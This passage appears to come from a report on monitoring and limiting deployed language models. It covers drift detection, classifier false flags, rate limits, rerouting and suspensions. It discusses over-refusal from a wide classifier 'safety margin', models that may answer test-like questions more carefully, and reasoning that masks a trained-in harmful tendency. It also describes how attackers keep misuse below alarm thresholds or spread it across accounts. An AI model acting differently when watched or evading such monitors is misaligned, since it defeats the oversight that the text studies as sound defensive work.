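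Kaplan fine-tuned two small open models on medical advice, varying the share that was subtly harmful to create changes of known strength. The method could reliably detect shifts of a few percentage points. However, in a preliminary run covering seven traits, the overall score did not change even though two traits had clearly shifted. A company that tracks only one safety score could miss this kind of change.

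One of the two models, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason step by step before it answers. With reasoning on, its answers looked no worse than those of a model trained on correct advice, even when three-quarters of its training advice was harmful. They changed visibly only when the harmful share reached 90 percent. When Kaplan switched reasoning off, the answers got steadily worse as the harmful share increased. An operator that shortens a model's reasoning to save time could therefore expose a tendency that its tests had missed, so Kaplan recommends testing with reasoning both on and off.

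These were small models that Kaplan had deliberately changed, and a provider's ordinary updates may have different effects. Models may also recognise test questions and answer them more carefully than real ones. Answers to the questions that looked most like tests drifted no less than answers to the others, but Kaplan does not rule the problem out.

### The cumulative sum test

Whatever signal a company chooses, it needs a rule for deciding when a change is large enough to matter. Suppose classifiers normally flag 0.1 percent of requests, and staff want to know quickly if the share rises to 0.3 percent. At 1,000 requests a minute, flags would rise from one a minute to three.

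A simple rule would raise an alarm whenever three flags arrived in the same minute, but this would happen by chance about 115 times on a normal day. If staff set the threshold at eight flags instead, false alarms would come about 68 days apart, but the rule would take an average of 84 minutes to detect the real rise. It is slow because it does not use the counts from earlier minutes.

The *cumulative sum test*, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up the evidence instead. After each request *t*, software updates a running sum:

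S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + ℓ(t))

Here ℓ(t) is the log-likelihood ratio, the natural logarithm of how probable the observation would be after the change divided by how probable it would be before. The software raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold *b*. Because the sum cannot fall below zero, a month of normal observations cannot lower it so far that the next alarm is delayed.

In this example, a flagged request adds ln(0.003/0.001), or about 1.1, and an unflagged one subtracts about 0.002. On a normal day, one flag a minute adds 1.1 while the other requests subtract 2.0, so the sum keeps falling back towards zero. After the change, three flags a minute add 3.3, and the sum rises by about 1.3 a minute.

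The threshold determines how often false alarms occur. *Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025) recounts Gary Lorden's 1971 proof that a threshold of ln γ keeps the average time to a false alarm at γ observations or more. With a threshold *b* of ln(10⁸), about 18.4, that average is at least 100 million requests, or 69 days. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) gives the detection delay as roughly *b* divided by the sum's average rise per request after the change. Here that is 18.4 divided by 0.0013, or about 14,200 requests, which take 14 minutes.

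Lowering the threshold speeds up detection only slightly. With *b* = ln(10⁶), detection would take between 10 and 11 minutes, but the guaranteed average time between false alarms would fall from 69 days to 17 hours. Raising the threshold to ln(10¹⁰) would increase that guaranteed average to 19 years, and detection would take only about 18 minutes.

An alarm means that the flagged share has probably risen, but it doesn't identify the cause, which could be anything from a new jailbreak to a stricter classifier. The last time the test's sum stood at zero is a rough estimate of when the change began, so staff can check what they released shortly before then.

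The guarantee of 69 days also assumes that requests are independent, but they often aren't. A user whose script sends 20 flagged requests within a few seconds adds about 22 to the sum, which is enough to trigger the alarm. The company can reduce this problem by counting each user at most once an hour. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues for using such alarms on refusals, invented facts and other behaviour, but warns that people adapt their prompts to earlier answers and that tools feed their results back into the conversation. Versions of the test exist for dependent data, but they need a realistic model of how each request depends on the last.

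### Rare harm and false flags

A cumulative sum can show that the share of requests flagged has risen, even if no one knows which flags are correct. Staff who want to identify the harmful requests face the *base-rate problem*: if harm is rare, most of the requests that even an accurate classifier flags are harmless.

A service might receive 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. If its classifier catches 99 percent of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of the harmless ones, it will flag 99 harmful requests and about 50,000 harmless ones, so only about one flag in 500 will be correct. At two minutes per flag, the company would have to pay for about 1,670 hours of review a day.

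The usual remedy is a second check, such as a larger model that is too expensive to run on all the traffic but can easily be run on the half a percent that the classifier flagged. If this model has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the first classifier's, it keeps 98 of the harmful requests and discards all but about 250 of the harmless ones. The reviewers' work then falls to less than 12 hours.

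But two models trained on similar data may well make the same mistakes. Both might flag crime novelists who ask about poisons. If the second check confirms a fifth of the first classifier's false flags, 10,000 remain.

| Check | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Share of flags that are correct | Daily reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First classifier only | 99 | About 50,000 | 0.2% | 1,670 hours |
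| With a second check, unrelated mistakes | 98 | About 250 | 28% | 12 hours |
| With a second check that repeats a fifth of the false flags | 98 | About 10,000 | 1% | 337 hours |

A second check also makes changes easier to detect. If harmful requests doubled from 100 to 200 a day, the first classifier would flag about 99 more requests. Its daily total of 50,000 varies by more than 200 by chance, so nobody would notice the increase. If a second check's mistakes were unrelated to the first's, the number of requests flagged by both would rise from 348 to 446, an increase of about five times the usual random variation. But the second check runs only on requests that the first classifier flags, so a jailbreak that fools the first may never reach it.

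### Detecting changes from outside

Customers don't see the provider's internal figures, and a provider can change a model without changing its name. Researchers have therefore developed tests that need only ordinary access to the API. In the method from *Model Equality Testing* (2024), which later studies use as a baseline, the tester collects answers to the same prompts from two services, or from one service at two times, and calculates whether the two sets plausibly come from the same distribution. *You've Changed* (2025) shows that even simple features of the text, such as word count and the share of words longer than six letters, can distinguish models.

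*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the equality test to three unofficial resellers of well-known models. One reseller's "GPT-5" and "GPT-4o-mini" gave answers statistically different from those of the official versions on both a mathematics and a science test. A reseller that passes may still not serve the real model, because the test covers only the prompts in the sample.

Comparing whole answers every hour is expensive. DailyBench, which ran a set of benchmarks on five models four times a day, stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a much cheaper method, in which the tester sends the letter "x" and requests one token in reply, along with the probabilities that the model assigned to its most likely tokens. These probabilities vary a little even when the model stays the same, so the test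 compares averages over many requests.

To measure the method's accuracy, they made 58 slightly altered versions of each of five open models. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, their test scored 0.915, the equality test 0.670 and a set of 100 algebra questions 0.878. The lead over the algebra questions is small enough to be chance, but at GPT-4.1's prices, a year of hourly checks would cost 14 cents with the letter "x" and $332 with the algebra questions.

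The team then watched 189 API endpoints (specific models at specific providers) for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with openly published weights, which users might expect to be more stable. Nobody knows how many of the changes were real. Two providers refused to give details and two others did not reply. In one case, only the text of the tokens changed and the probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a trivial change in the software that turns numbers into words.

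In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026), Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues detect changes to a model without using its token probabilities. Only 23 percent of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return those probabilities. They use prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely reply, and set the model to always choose its top token. Repeated requests then return a mix of the two tokens, but even a tiny change to the weights can break the tie and make every reply the same.

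When two replies are equally likely, three samples will all match a quarter of the time by chance, so the method averages over five such prompts. It scored 0.9 on a similar set of altered models and cost $2.20 a year. In a 23-day trial on 53 commercial endpoints, the researchers counted only shifts that lasted at least four days and found eight. One matched a public notice from the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter model to a different model twice that size.

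Developers could also run these tests on their own services, as the 2025 paper suggests. The tests would quickly catch an accidental change to the weights, but they flag harmless changes as readily as dangerous ones and cannot distinguish a new model from a new chip. They could also miss a fault that affects few requests. When Anthropic's routing error began, it affected 0.8 percent of requests to Sonnet 4, so an hourly check would have encountered it about once every five days. The tests also would not detect a new jailbreak, because the model itself would not have changed.

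### Gradual drift

Slow changes are harder to detect than sudden ones. The cumulative sum in the example is tuned to a tripling of the flagged share, and it tends to fall back towards zero when the share is below about 0.18 percent. If the share settled at 0.15 percent, which is 50 percent above normal, the test might not raise an alarm for a very long time. An attacker who knew the threshold could keep harmful requests below it. Staff can run a second sum tuned to a smaller rise, but it would take longer to give a result. At the same false-alarm setting, a rise from 0.1 to 0.11 percent would take more than two and a half days to detect.

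Staff can also come to regard drift as normal. Suppose the flagged share grows by 1 percent of its value each week, and staff compare each week only with the one before. The weekly increase is about 100 flags in 10,000, no more than ordinary random variation, yet after a year the share is up by two-thirds. Comparing each week with a fixed reference week would reveal the trend within about two months. But the company's customers also change over a year, so comparisons with an older reference week will pick up more harmless differences.

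Sometimes there is no healthy period to use as a reference. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that performance in long dialogues began to decline at the first turn, before any baseline could be collected. In a further experiment, the researchers removed this background decline and introduced drift on a schedule. A cumulative sum rule tuned on GPT-4o-mini detected only 6 of 18 drifting dialogues with Llama-3 70B and 1 of 18 with Gemma 3 12B. Another rule detected 11 with Llama and 16 with Gemma, but also raised alarms in 6 and 3, respectively, of the 12 dialogues without drift. A company that replaces its model should therefore expect to recalibrate its alarms.

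### Too many alarms

Averages over a whole service can hide a fault in one part of it. If the flagged share triples on one of 200 equal groups of servers, the overall share rises only from 0.1 to 0.101 percent. Staff can run a separate test for each group, but each test receives only five requests a minute, so the 14-minute delay becomes about two days.

A company can also watch more signals, but it will get more false alarms. If it monitors 200 figures and each produces a false alarm every 69 days, it will get about three false alarms a day. If real problems occur once a month, only about one alarm in 90 is real, and an engineer who has investigated dozens of false alarms may stop looking carefully. In Microsoft's AI services, 11.0 percent of the incidents that monitors raised were false alarms, compared with 3.8 percent in its other services, and Chen and colleagues report that such alarms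 delay work on real incidents. False alarms do more harm when work stops unless staff clear the alarm in time, as under OpenAI's 30-minute rule.

Alarms also tend to come in groups. A single news story could raise refusals, classifier flags and user complaints within the same hour. The three alarms would then share one harmless cause, so they shouldn't be counted as independent evidence of a fault. Staff can group alarms that begin together and check a signal that the suspected cause would not affect. If the daily test questions still get their usual answers, a change in use becomes more likely, although a fault that the questions don't cover remains possible.

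Including instructions with each alarm also helps. Chen and colleagues found that engineers resolved incidents faster when they had a troubleshooting guide, though companies probably write guides mainly for familiar problems, which are easier to fix anyway. Reviewers who check flagged conversations may spend whole shifts reading about violence or abuse, so Microsoft recommends rotating them and scheduling breaks, and accepts having fewer people available at any one time.

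## Automated limits on use and capability

Automated limits can restrict a model while an engineer is still working out what an alarm means. With only an alarm, a model receiving 1,000 requests a minute would answer 30,000 of them if the engineer took half an hour. Staff choose in advance what the software measures, what value triggers a restriction and what is restricted, so the software can act before anyone has diagnosed the problem. But this means staff have to guess which quantities will matter.

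Most of the limits that users run into exist mainly to ration computing capacity. A company has a finite number of chips, so it caps each customer's use to stop a few from crowding out the rest, and gives bigger customers higher caps. Safety limits restrict use because the model's answers could cause harm. The same software can enforce both kinds of limit. Anthropic's *Rate limits*, a guide for businesses that use its API, says the caps are meant to "mitigate misuse and manage capacity".

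Rationing computing capacity and limiting misuse can call for different rules. Anthropic mostly doesn't count text its servers have stored from an earlier request toward its input caps, and it charges a fraction of the usual price for that text. A customer with a cap of 2 million tokens a minute can therefore send 10 million if 80 percent of the input is stored text. This is a sensible way to ration chips, but it makes less sense for limiting misuse, since an attacker who sends the same long instructions with every request benefits as much as a hospital that does so.

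A capacity limit can also prevent harm unintentionally. In the first invented case from O'Brien and colleagues, the hourly cap had kept dangerous agents from working properly until the company raised it. Before raising a cap because it has bought more chips, a company should therefore check what else the cap has been preventing.

### The token bucket

Anthropic enforces its rate limits with the *token bucket* algorithm. Each account has a bucket that holds at most *B* permits. The permits are the "tokens" in the name, not the tokens of text that models read and write. Software adds *r* permits a second until the bucket is full, and each request uses one. When the bucket is empty, the software refuses requests until new permits arrive.

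Suppose *B* is 100 and *r* is 1. A program that has been idle for a while sends 150 requests at once. The software admits 100 and refuses 50. From then on it admits one request a second. If the program pauses for 20 seconds, 20 permits accumulate, and it can send another 20 requests at once.

In any period of *t* seconds, an account can use the permits it had at the start, which are at most *B*, and those that arrive during the period, which are at most *rt*. It can therefore make at most

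B + rt

requests. In an hour, that is 100 + 3,600, or 3,700. The size of the bucket determines how large a sudden burst can be, and the refill rate determines almost everything about the total over a day.

A simpler rule would allow 3,600 requests an hour and reset the count on the hour. But a program could then send 3,600 requests at 12:59 and another 3,600 at 1:00, or 7,200 in about two minutes. The token bucket in the example never allows more than 220 in two minutes.

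Staff can tighten a bucket without knowing what is wrong with the model. If 1 percent of answers are harmful, an account that makes 3,700 requests in an hour will receive about 37 harmful answers. If staff cut the bucket's size and refill rate to a tenth, the account will receive about four. This gives the company time to look for the cause, but the account also loses nine-tenths of its good answers.

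Lowering the cap on requests works on programs and agents that make thousands of them. A person who asks a chatbot 20 questions an hour never reaches the cap and keeps receiving bad answers at the same rate. A lower cap would have done almost nothing to reduce the harm from the flattering version of ChatGPT, which occurred in ordinary conversations.

Anthropic also has a *ramp limit*, which caps how fast a customer's use of a model can grow. The software allows a fixed step above the customer's highest recent use per minute. A thief who steals a small firm's API key could not immediately use it at full speed, even if the firm's ordinary limit is high, but could increase use by one step a minute until reaching that limit. The ramp limit would also slow a firm whose new product becomes popular overnight.

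### Accounts, organisations and the whole service

A company has to decide whose requests count toward the same limit. Anthropic sets its limits for each organisation and allows the organisation to divide them among its own projects. In its example, an organisation that may send 40,000 tokens of input a minute restricts one project to 30,000, so that a runaway program there can't use up the whole allowance. New organisations may start with lower limits until they build up a history, partly to prevent fraud and abuse. Anthropic also caps monthly spending, at $500 in the lowest standard tier. After an organisation reaches the cap, the API rejects its requests until the next month unless it obtains a higher limit.

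How many innocent people lose access under a limit meant to stop abuse depends on whether it applies to a single user or a whole business. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes the rules for API models that could give serious help to hackers. If suspicious activity passes certain thresholds, OpenAI may temporarily revoke access to the model. If a business labels each of its users with a separate identifier, OpenAI may revoke access for only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. Otherwise, the whole business may lose access. For example, if a coding school doesn't use identifiers, one student who practises break-ins on its chatbot could get the entire school cut off. A rival could also do this to a competitor on purpose, by opening an account there and asking for malware.

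Per-account limits do little to stop an attacker who spreads misuse over many accounts. Suppose software suspends any account that makes 50 suspicious requests in a week. An attacker with 1,000 accounts can make 40 requests from each, or 40,000 a week, without having any suspended. If the classifier flags these requests, they would add around 5,700 flags a day to the normal 1,440 or so in the previous section's example. The cumulative sum test described there would detect that increase, but it would not identify the accounts responsible.

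To find accounts controlled by the same person, the company has to link accounts that share a payment card, a network address or similar wording, but unrelated users, such as students in the same dormitory, may also share an address. The company can instead limit the whole service, for example by capping the number of emails that all customers' agents together may send per minute. This restricts total use even if every account stays within its own limit, but an attacker who uses up the shared allowance also stops everyone else's emails.

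### Circuit breakers and retries

Unlike a token bucket, which counts requests whether or not they succeed, a software *circuit breaker* counts failures and stops sending requests to a service that fails too often. The names of the breaker and its three states come from the electrical device, which can be confusing because "closed" means that everything is working.

While the breaker is *closed*, requests pass through and the software records how many fail. If, say, more than 20 of the last 100 fail, the breaker becomes *open*. It then blocks all requests for a set time, perhaps 30 seconds, and returns an error or uses a fallback. After that it becomes *half-open* and lets through a few test requests. If they all succeed, the breaker closes, but if one fails, it opens again and the wait starts over.

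GitHub offers programmers a choice of models from several companies. On July 20, 2026, its provider for GPT-5.3 Codex was returning intermittent errors, so GitHub used an automatic fallback to reroute traffic while the two companies worked on the problem (GitHub, 2026). Some users could still see failed or interrupted responses. GitHub didn't specify in its public notices whether a circuit breaker controlled the switch.

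In principle, a company could set the breaker to count classifier flags instead of errors, so that it cuts off a model that starts producing dangerous answers. But the few test requests sent in the half-open state may not reveal whether the model is fixed. Five requests will usually show whether a crashed server has recovered. If a fault spoils 0.8 percent of answers, as Anthropic's routing error did at first, five requests will all miss it 96 percent of the time, and the breaker will close and restore traffic to a model that is still faulty. The company can avoid this by requiring a person to close the breaker, but the automated limit then becomes a halt that lasts until someone lifts it.

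Customers' programs can overload a fallback by immediately retrying failed requests. Suppose a fallback can answer 800 requests a minute, and a breaker sends it the main model's 1,000. Without retries, 200 requests a minute would go unanswered. But if each program immediately repeats a failed request up to three times, and every attempt has the same chance of success, the fallback will receive about 2,400 attempts a minute and refuse two-thirds of them. It will still answer at most 800 a minute, and fewer if refusing requests uses some of its capacity.

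The usual remedy is to make programs wait before trying again. Anthropic's refusals generally include the number of seconds to wait, and it advises customers to increase their traffic gradually after hitting a ramp limit. Ramp limits can cause problems for customers who keep a second model in reserve. Because they have hardly used that model, its ramp limit may be low and could block much of the traffic they send in an emergency, even if their ordinary rate limit would allow it. Customers can check for this by rehearsing the switch.

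### Sessions, tools and autonomy

If the problem is what the model can do, the software can remove an ability without limiting the number of requests. A session cap ends a conversation after a set number of messages. The next conversation starts without the earlier text, which may have included the model's own mistakes or a user's persistent attempts to talk it into breaking its rules. A determined user can paste the old conversation into a new one, so a cap is better at preventing accidental drift than deliberate attacks. It also interrupts people in the middle of long tasks, such as editing a contract.

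For agents, withdrawing a tool is often more useful. An operator might set up software that removes an agent's ability to delete files, but still lets it read them, if it deletes more than 20 in a minute. Staff don't need to know whether a bad instruction, a hacker or the model's own disposition caused the deletions, but they need to have foreseen that deletion could be a problem.

A company can also reduce an agent's autonomy without taking away its tools. O'Brien and colleagues suggest stopping a model from repeatedly setting itself new sub-goals, or allowing it to answer questions but not carry out tasks. They also suggest that a company could apply such limits only to high-stakes uses. An agent that books restaurants could then continue as before, while one that adjusts a water utility's pumps would need an engineer to approve each change. Approving every step takes time, and engineers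 can become as careless about approvals as about false alarms.

### Rerouting to a weaker model

Instead of refusing a request, a company can send it to a weaker model, which may be unable to do much damage. Companies have used this for several kinds of risk. In September 2025, some users noticed that GPT-4o was passing their conversations to a model they had not chosen. Digitpatrox's *OpenAI is routing GPT-4o to safety models when it detects harmful activities* reports that this happened with sensitive or emotional subjects, and that OpenAI confirmed it after users became upset.

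OpenAI did something similar with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model released in February 2026. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was highly capable at hacking but could not rule it out, so it applied the stricter safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, classifiers looked for signs of suspicious activity and routed high-risk traffic to the older GPT-5.2. The blogger thezvi, in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, summarises the system as two stages of monitoring, one to find questions about cybersecurity and another to judge whether they are safe to answer. OpenAI also tracked a risk level for each account.

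OpenAI expected the rerouting to affect very little traffic, but admitted that it could catch legitimate security work and even activity unrelated to security. At first the system checked whole accounts, so a programmer wrongly flagged as a hacker could get the weaker model even for harmless work. To get GPT-5.3-Codex back, the programmer had to verify their identity through the Trusted Access for Cyber programme. OpenAI acknowledged that verification would not suit everyone and planned to check individual requests in most cases.

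The notices were not ready either. At one point only a test version of OpenAI's command-line program notified users when it had rerouted them, and the company promised to add the message to its other products within days. In *Ask HN* (2026), a post on the forum Hacker News, a subscriber described a session that suddenly became slower and felt different. The subscriber turned on the program's logging and found a February 12 entry listing GPT-5.2 as the model that had answered. The subscriber later wrote that the problem had come back despite identity verification. One user's log can't show how common this was or whether the classifier caused it.

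One argument for rerouting people silently is that an attacker who learns at once that the classifier has caught a prompt can rephrase it until the message disappears. But the model's name appeared in OpenAI's logs, so an attacker who read them would have found out anyway, and ordinary customers were the most likely to remain unaware. Silence also makes faults harder to investigate, because users make the same complaint, that the model has suddenly become worse, when a server is misconfigured. Staff could spend days looking for a bug when the rerouting is working as intended.

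By June 2026, OpenAI had changed the design for some versions of GPT-5.6. When a request looks risky, the user sees a message that an additional safety check is under way, and the answer continues if it passes. If an account has recently made many potentially risky requests, the software may check everything it sends to these models, including harmless requests. OpenAI offers users a faster, less capable model while they wait, but does not switch them without asking. This seems a clear improvement on the February design, because a customer who has done nothing wrong mostly loses time and is told why.

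### Anthropic's safety margin

A classifier that blocks only requests it rates as probably harmful will let through some harmful ones that look innocent. Anthropic therefore sets its classifiers to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a "safety margin". A request has to look very clearly safe to get through, so the model refuses to help users with some reasonable work.

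Lowering the score at which a classifier blocks requests stops more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model receives a million requests about computer security, of which 1,000 are harmful, and the classifier scores each for how dangerous it looks. If the company blocks scores above 0.5, it might stop 900 harmful requests and 5,000 harmless ones. If it lowers the threshold to 0.1, it might stop 980 harmful requests and 40,000 harmless ones. The lower threshold stops 80 more harmful requests and 35,000 more harmless ones, or about 440 harmless requests for each harmful one. This is worthwhile only if one harmful answer is worse than 440 needless refusals, which is easy to believe if the answer helps someone break into a power station, but not if it helps someone guess a flatmate's Wi-Fi password.

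When the classifier blocks a wide margin of harmless requests around the dangerous ones, it also gives some protection against jailbreaks. Many jailbreaks unlock only one narrow behaviour, and with a wide margin that behaviour will often be harmless. A universal jailbreak, which unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, would get past the blocks on both harmless and dangerous requests. As of June 30, 2026, Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, though expert testers were still looking.

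Anthropic made the safety margin for Fable 5 much larger than for any earlier model because it wanted to release the model's other abilities widely. Researchers at Amazon then got the model to identify software vulnerabilities, which led to a government order that took the model offline. Anthropic tightened the safeguards again with a new classifier that blocks the researchers' technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic acknowledges this but gives no figure, so outsiders can't tell how many programmers are affected.

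When the classifiers block a request to Fable 5, the software notifies the user and sends the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. This makes it much easier to accept classifiers that block some harmless requests, since a programmer with an innocent question still gets an answer, though perhaps a worse one. But the fallback protects the public only if the older model can't do the same harm. In Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.8 could find the same vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had found for Amazon, and could write the same demonstration of how to exploit one of them. Anthropic says this is because the task was routine defensive work and never dangerous. If so, the new block inconveniences users and may prevent very little harm.

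### Failed checks, exemptions and expiry

Classifiers sometimes crash, so a company has to decide beforehand what happens to requests that arrive while one is down. A system that *fails open* answers them unchecked, and one that *fails closed*, like OpenAI's Control Room, refuses them. If a service receives 1,000 requests a minute and its classifier is down for ten minutes, failing open produces 10,000 unchecked answers, while failing closed produces 10,000 refusals, nearly all of them to people with harmless questions. Attackers can exploit either rule by overloading the classifier, which lets them bypass it if the system fails open and takes the service down if it fails closed.

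Whether a system should block a request (fail closed) or allow it (fail open) when review is unavailable depends on what the model is about to do. OpenAI advises developers whose agents can take sensitive cybersecurity actions to compare each tool call with what the customer has authorised, to pause ambiguous or high-risk changes for human approval, and to fail closed when no review is available. A scan of a company's network can usually wait until the reviewer is back, but a paramedic asking about a drug interaction can't wait, so that request could reasonably fail open.

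Exemptions protect people for whom a limit would be dangerous or would defeat the model's purpose. Security researchers, for example, need them because their work looks much like an attack. OpenAI ties its approvals for cyber work to a particular person or service, organisation, project and model, and an exemption for one of its programmes doesn't carry over to a more powerful one. Such narrow exemptions limit what a thief gains by stealing an approved account. Exemptions also have to be in place before an emergency, because a hospital that applies after losing access has to wait while someone verifies its identity.

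Temporary limits reduce the damage from mistakes. OpenAI's suspensions for suspicious cyber activity in the API last seven days, and a customer who needs access sooner can contact support. The extra checks on GPT-5.6 end once recent activity no longer looks risky, but new suspicious requests extend them. A fixed period is easier for innocent customers to plan around, but attackers can also wait it out, so a company may want to suspend an account for longer if it repeats the activity.

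| Limit | What triggers it | What the user gets | Notice | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex rerouting | Suspicious cyber activity, at first judged by account | Answers from GPT-5.2 | In the logs, and at first in only one program | User joins Trusted Access |
| GPT-5.6 extra checks | A risky request, or many recent ones | A delay, sometimes a refusal | Message on screen | Recent activity stops looking risky |
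| OpenAI's API limits for cyber models | Suspicious activity above a threshold | No access to the model, for one user or a whole organisation | Error code | After seven days, or earlier through support |
| Fable 5 classifiers | A request that does not look clearly safe | An answer from Opus 4.8 | Notification | Covers only the blocked request |

### Wrongful suspensions

On June 5, 2026, OpenAI mistakenly suspended some customers' accounts. On its status page, it attributed the suspensions to "an issue" but did not explain what the issue was, how many people it affected or whether a safety system was involved.

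Pingoru's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026) reproduces OpenAI's status notices with their times. OpenAI began investigating at 1:26 p.m. UTC and identified a problem with account access within an hour. It acknowledged the wrongful suspensions at 3:19 p.m. and declared at 4:09 p.m. that all services had recovered. Three hours later it was still repairing subscriptions, and at 9:19 p.m. it was finding more affected users. It closed the incident at 6:16 the next morning, nearly 17 hours after opening it.

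Some users said their problems lasted longer. In *Account Suspension Appeal*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a computer science student said the suspension came at 5:53 p.m. on June 5, well after OpenAI had first declared the problem solved. The student had appealed for days without an answer and could not reach saved notes and conversations. Another customer wrote in *Subscription cancelled after wrongful ban* that OpenAI had lifted a ban on July 6 but could not restore the paid subscription that had ended with it. These accounts are one-sided, and the student's suspension may have had a different cause, but they suggest that lifting a suspension does not automatically undo its effects.

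More complaints followed in November, according to *Пользователи ChatGPT жалуются на внезапные блокировки аккаунтов без предупреждения* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site ixbt.com. One subscriber on the $200-a-month plan suspected that connecting through servers in several countries had triggered the block, but had no confirmation. Another said OpenAI had blocked their account over a supposed link to one it had closed earlier. Companies need to link accounts to catch an attacker who has 1,000 of them, but they will sometimes link accounts that belong to unrelated people. A third user said an appeal had been automatically rejected twice, once after about a minute. OpenAI had not explained the complaints, and nobody outside the company knew how many of the blocks were mistakes.

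Automated appeals are unlikely to correct errors in automated suspensions. If the first system suspended someone because of a shared network address, and the appeal system checks the same address, it will probably reach the same result. The customer needs a human reviewer who can consider new information, such as a letter from an employer or an explanation of why the account was used in three countries that week. Human reviewers cost more than software, so a company that suspends thousands of accounts has to decide in advance how many reviewers it will pay for.

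A limit can also stop the wrong people because the software has miscounted their usage. In late June 2026, subscribers to OpenAI's programming tool Codex complained that they were using up their allowances unusually fast. ASCII.jp's *Codexで使用制限にすぐ到達する問題 OpenAIが緊急調査* (2026) reports that the Codex team spent a Sunday searching its logs for the cause. Users suspected changes of model or the extra agents that Codex starts to help with a task. If they were correct, the count may have been right and Codex was doing more work than they expected, but the limit would still have kept them from finishing their jobs.

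### Automatic and manual triggers

The obvious reason to let software apply a limit without human approval is speed. An agent that sends 50 emails a second will send 15,000 in the five minutes an engineer spends reading the alert. O'Brien and colleagues recommend automatic triggers when a failure develops quickly, and when a company has promised to act at a certain threshold and needs to do so reliably.

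Reliability matters because a manager who has to decide on the spot may be under pressure. If the model launched that morning and a large customer is giving a demonstration in an hour, the manager has a strong reason to wait for one more measurement. Staff who set the threshold a month earlier were not under that pressure. The advantage of setting it early is lost if someone can quietly raise the threshold on the day, so a company that wants to keep this advantage should record every change and require a second person to approve it.

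People are better at judging context than automated limits are. A request to list the weak points in a bank's login page could come from a criminal or from the bank's own security team, and a member of staff can phone the bank to check. O'Brien and colleagues therefore want people to be able to act when monitoring or preset thresholds miss a problem, and to decide cases that need careful thought.

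A company can let software impose limits where a mistake would do little damage, and leave the more consequential decisions to people. In O'Brien and colleagues' second hypothetical case, software immediately removes users it flags for attacking the model's filters, while managers meet to decide whether to withdraw the model from everyone. OpenAI's cyber rules follow this pattern less closely. They mention human review and warnings before the company cuts off a single identified user, but not before it cuts off an organisation that hasn't labelled its users, where a mistake would affect far more people.

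## What a halt costs the people who depend on the model

Unlike a wrongful suspension, which stops one customer, a halt stops everyone who uses the model, and nearly all of them have done nothing wrong. How much they lose depends on what they use the model for and whether they can get the work done some other way.

### Who pays for a halt

People who use a chatbot at work mostly lose time. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, asked ten frequent users in South Korea, six of them students, to go without language models for four working days and keep a diary. The participants put tasks off or gave them up, and some settled for worse writing. A private English teacher took so much longer to find materials that she had to change her schedule or work overtime. Participants also understood their work better and felt that it was more their own. All ten knew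 in advance when they would have to stop, so a sudden halt would probably be more disruptive.

A halt can take a business's product offline if the product calls the model through the API. Suppose 600 customers an hour contact a travel company's chatbot, and its staff can handle 150 an hour. A four-hour halt leaves 1,800 customers waiting. If the chatbot can then handle 900 an hour and the staff return to their usual work, clearing the backlog takes another six hours. The customers will probably blame the travel company, which did not order the halt and may not know why it happened.

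O'Brien and colleagues warn that a shutdown could lead to deaths in some industries. An emergency dispatcher who uses a model to translate calls can't wait ten minutes for it to come back, while a law firm can go without the model for an afternoon and suffer no lasting harm.

Some people rely on a chatbot for company or for help in a crisis. Oh and colleagues deliberately left emotional dependence out of their study, and lost working hours are a poor measure of it. A fallback may not help these users much, because they may want the model they know. When OpenAI rerouted emotional conversations with GPT-4o to another model in 2025, users were upset even though they still got answers. A company can at least explain why the model is gone and show crisis-line numbers on the page that replaces the chat.

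The developer loses revenue while the model is down and may owe refunds. It may also permanently lose customers to a less cautious rival.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On March 31, 2023, Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and OpenAI cut off users there until April 28. Two research teams used the ban to measure what programmers lost. Using a method called difference-in-differences, they compared the change in activity on GitHub, where programmers store and share code, between Italy and countries that kept access.

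In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) followed 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks. During Italy's ChatGPT ban, Italian developers' output (new projects, code updates and proposed changes) fell by 6.4 percent relative to the other two countries. Their use of new programming languages fell by 8.4 percent. The average Italian developer made about six contributions a week, so the loss was about 0.4 contributions a week. But this average includes people who never used ChatGPT. If a quarter of the developers used it and the ban did not affect the rest, users' output would have fallen by about 26 percent.

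Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, studied more than 36,000 users, but only for four working days before the ChatGPT ban and four after it. They found no overall drop in output among experienced developers, though their routine work, such as fixing bugs, fell slightly. Less experienced developers were about 10 percent more likely to produce something in the first two working days of the ban. One possible reason is that ChatGPT often gave wrong answers to programming questions at the time, and beginners were slow to notice. The first version of the study, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), instead emphasised that among users affiliated with an organisation, the chance of publishing a software release halved in the first two working days and then recovered.

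Bonabi and colleagues argue that four days is too short because software takes weeks to design, write and test. That is reasonable, but it doesn't fully explain why they found the largest losses among beginners, who did better in the other study. The two teams also used different comparison countries and measured output differently. I would not put much weight on either figure alone, but together they suggest a modest average loss over a month and an unclear effect in the first few days.

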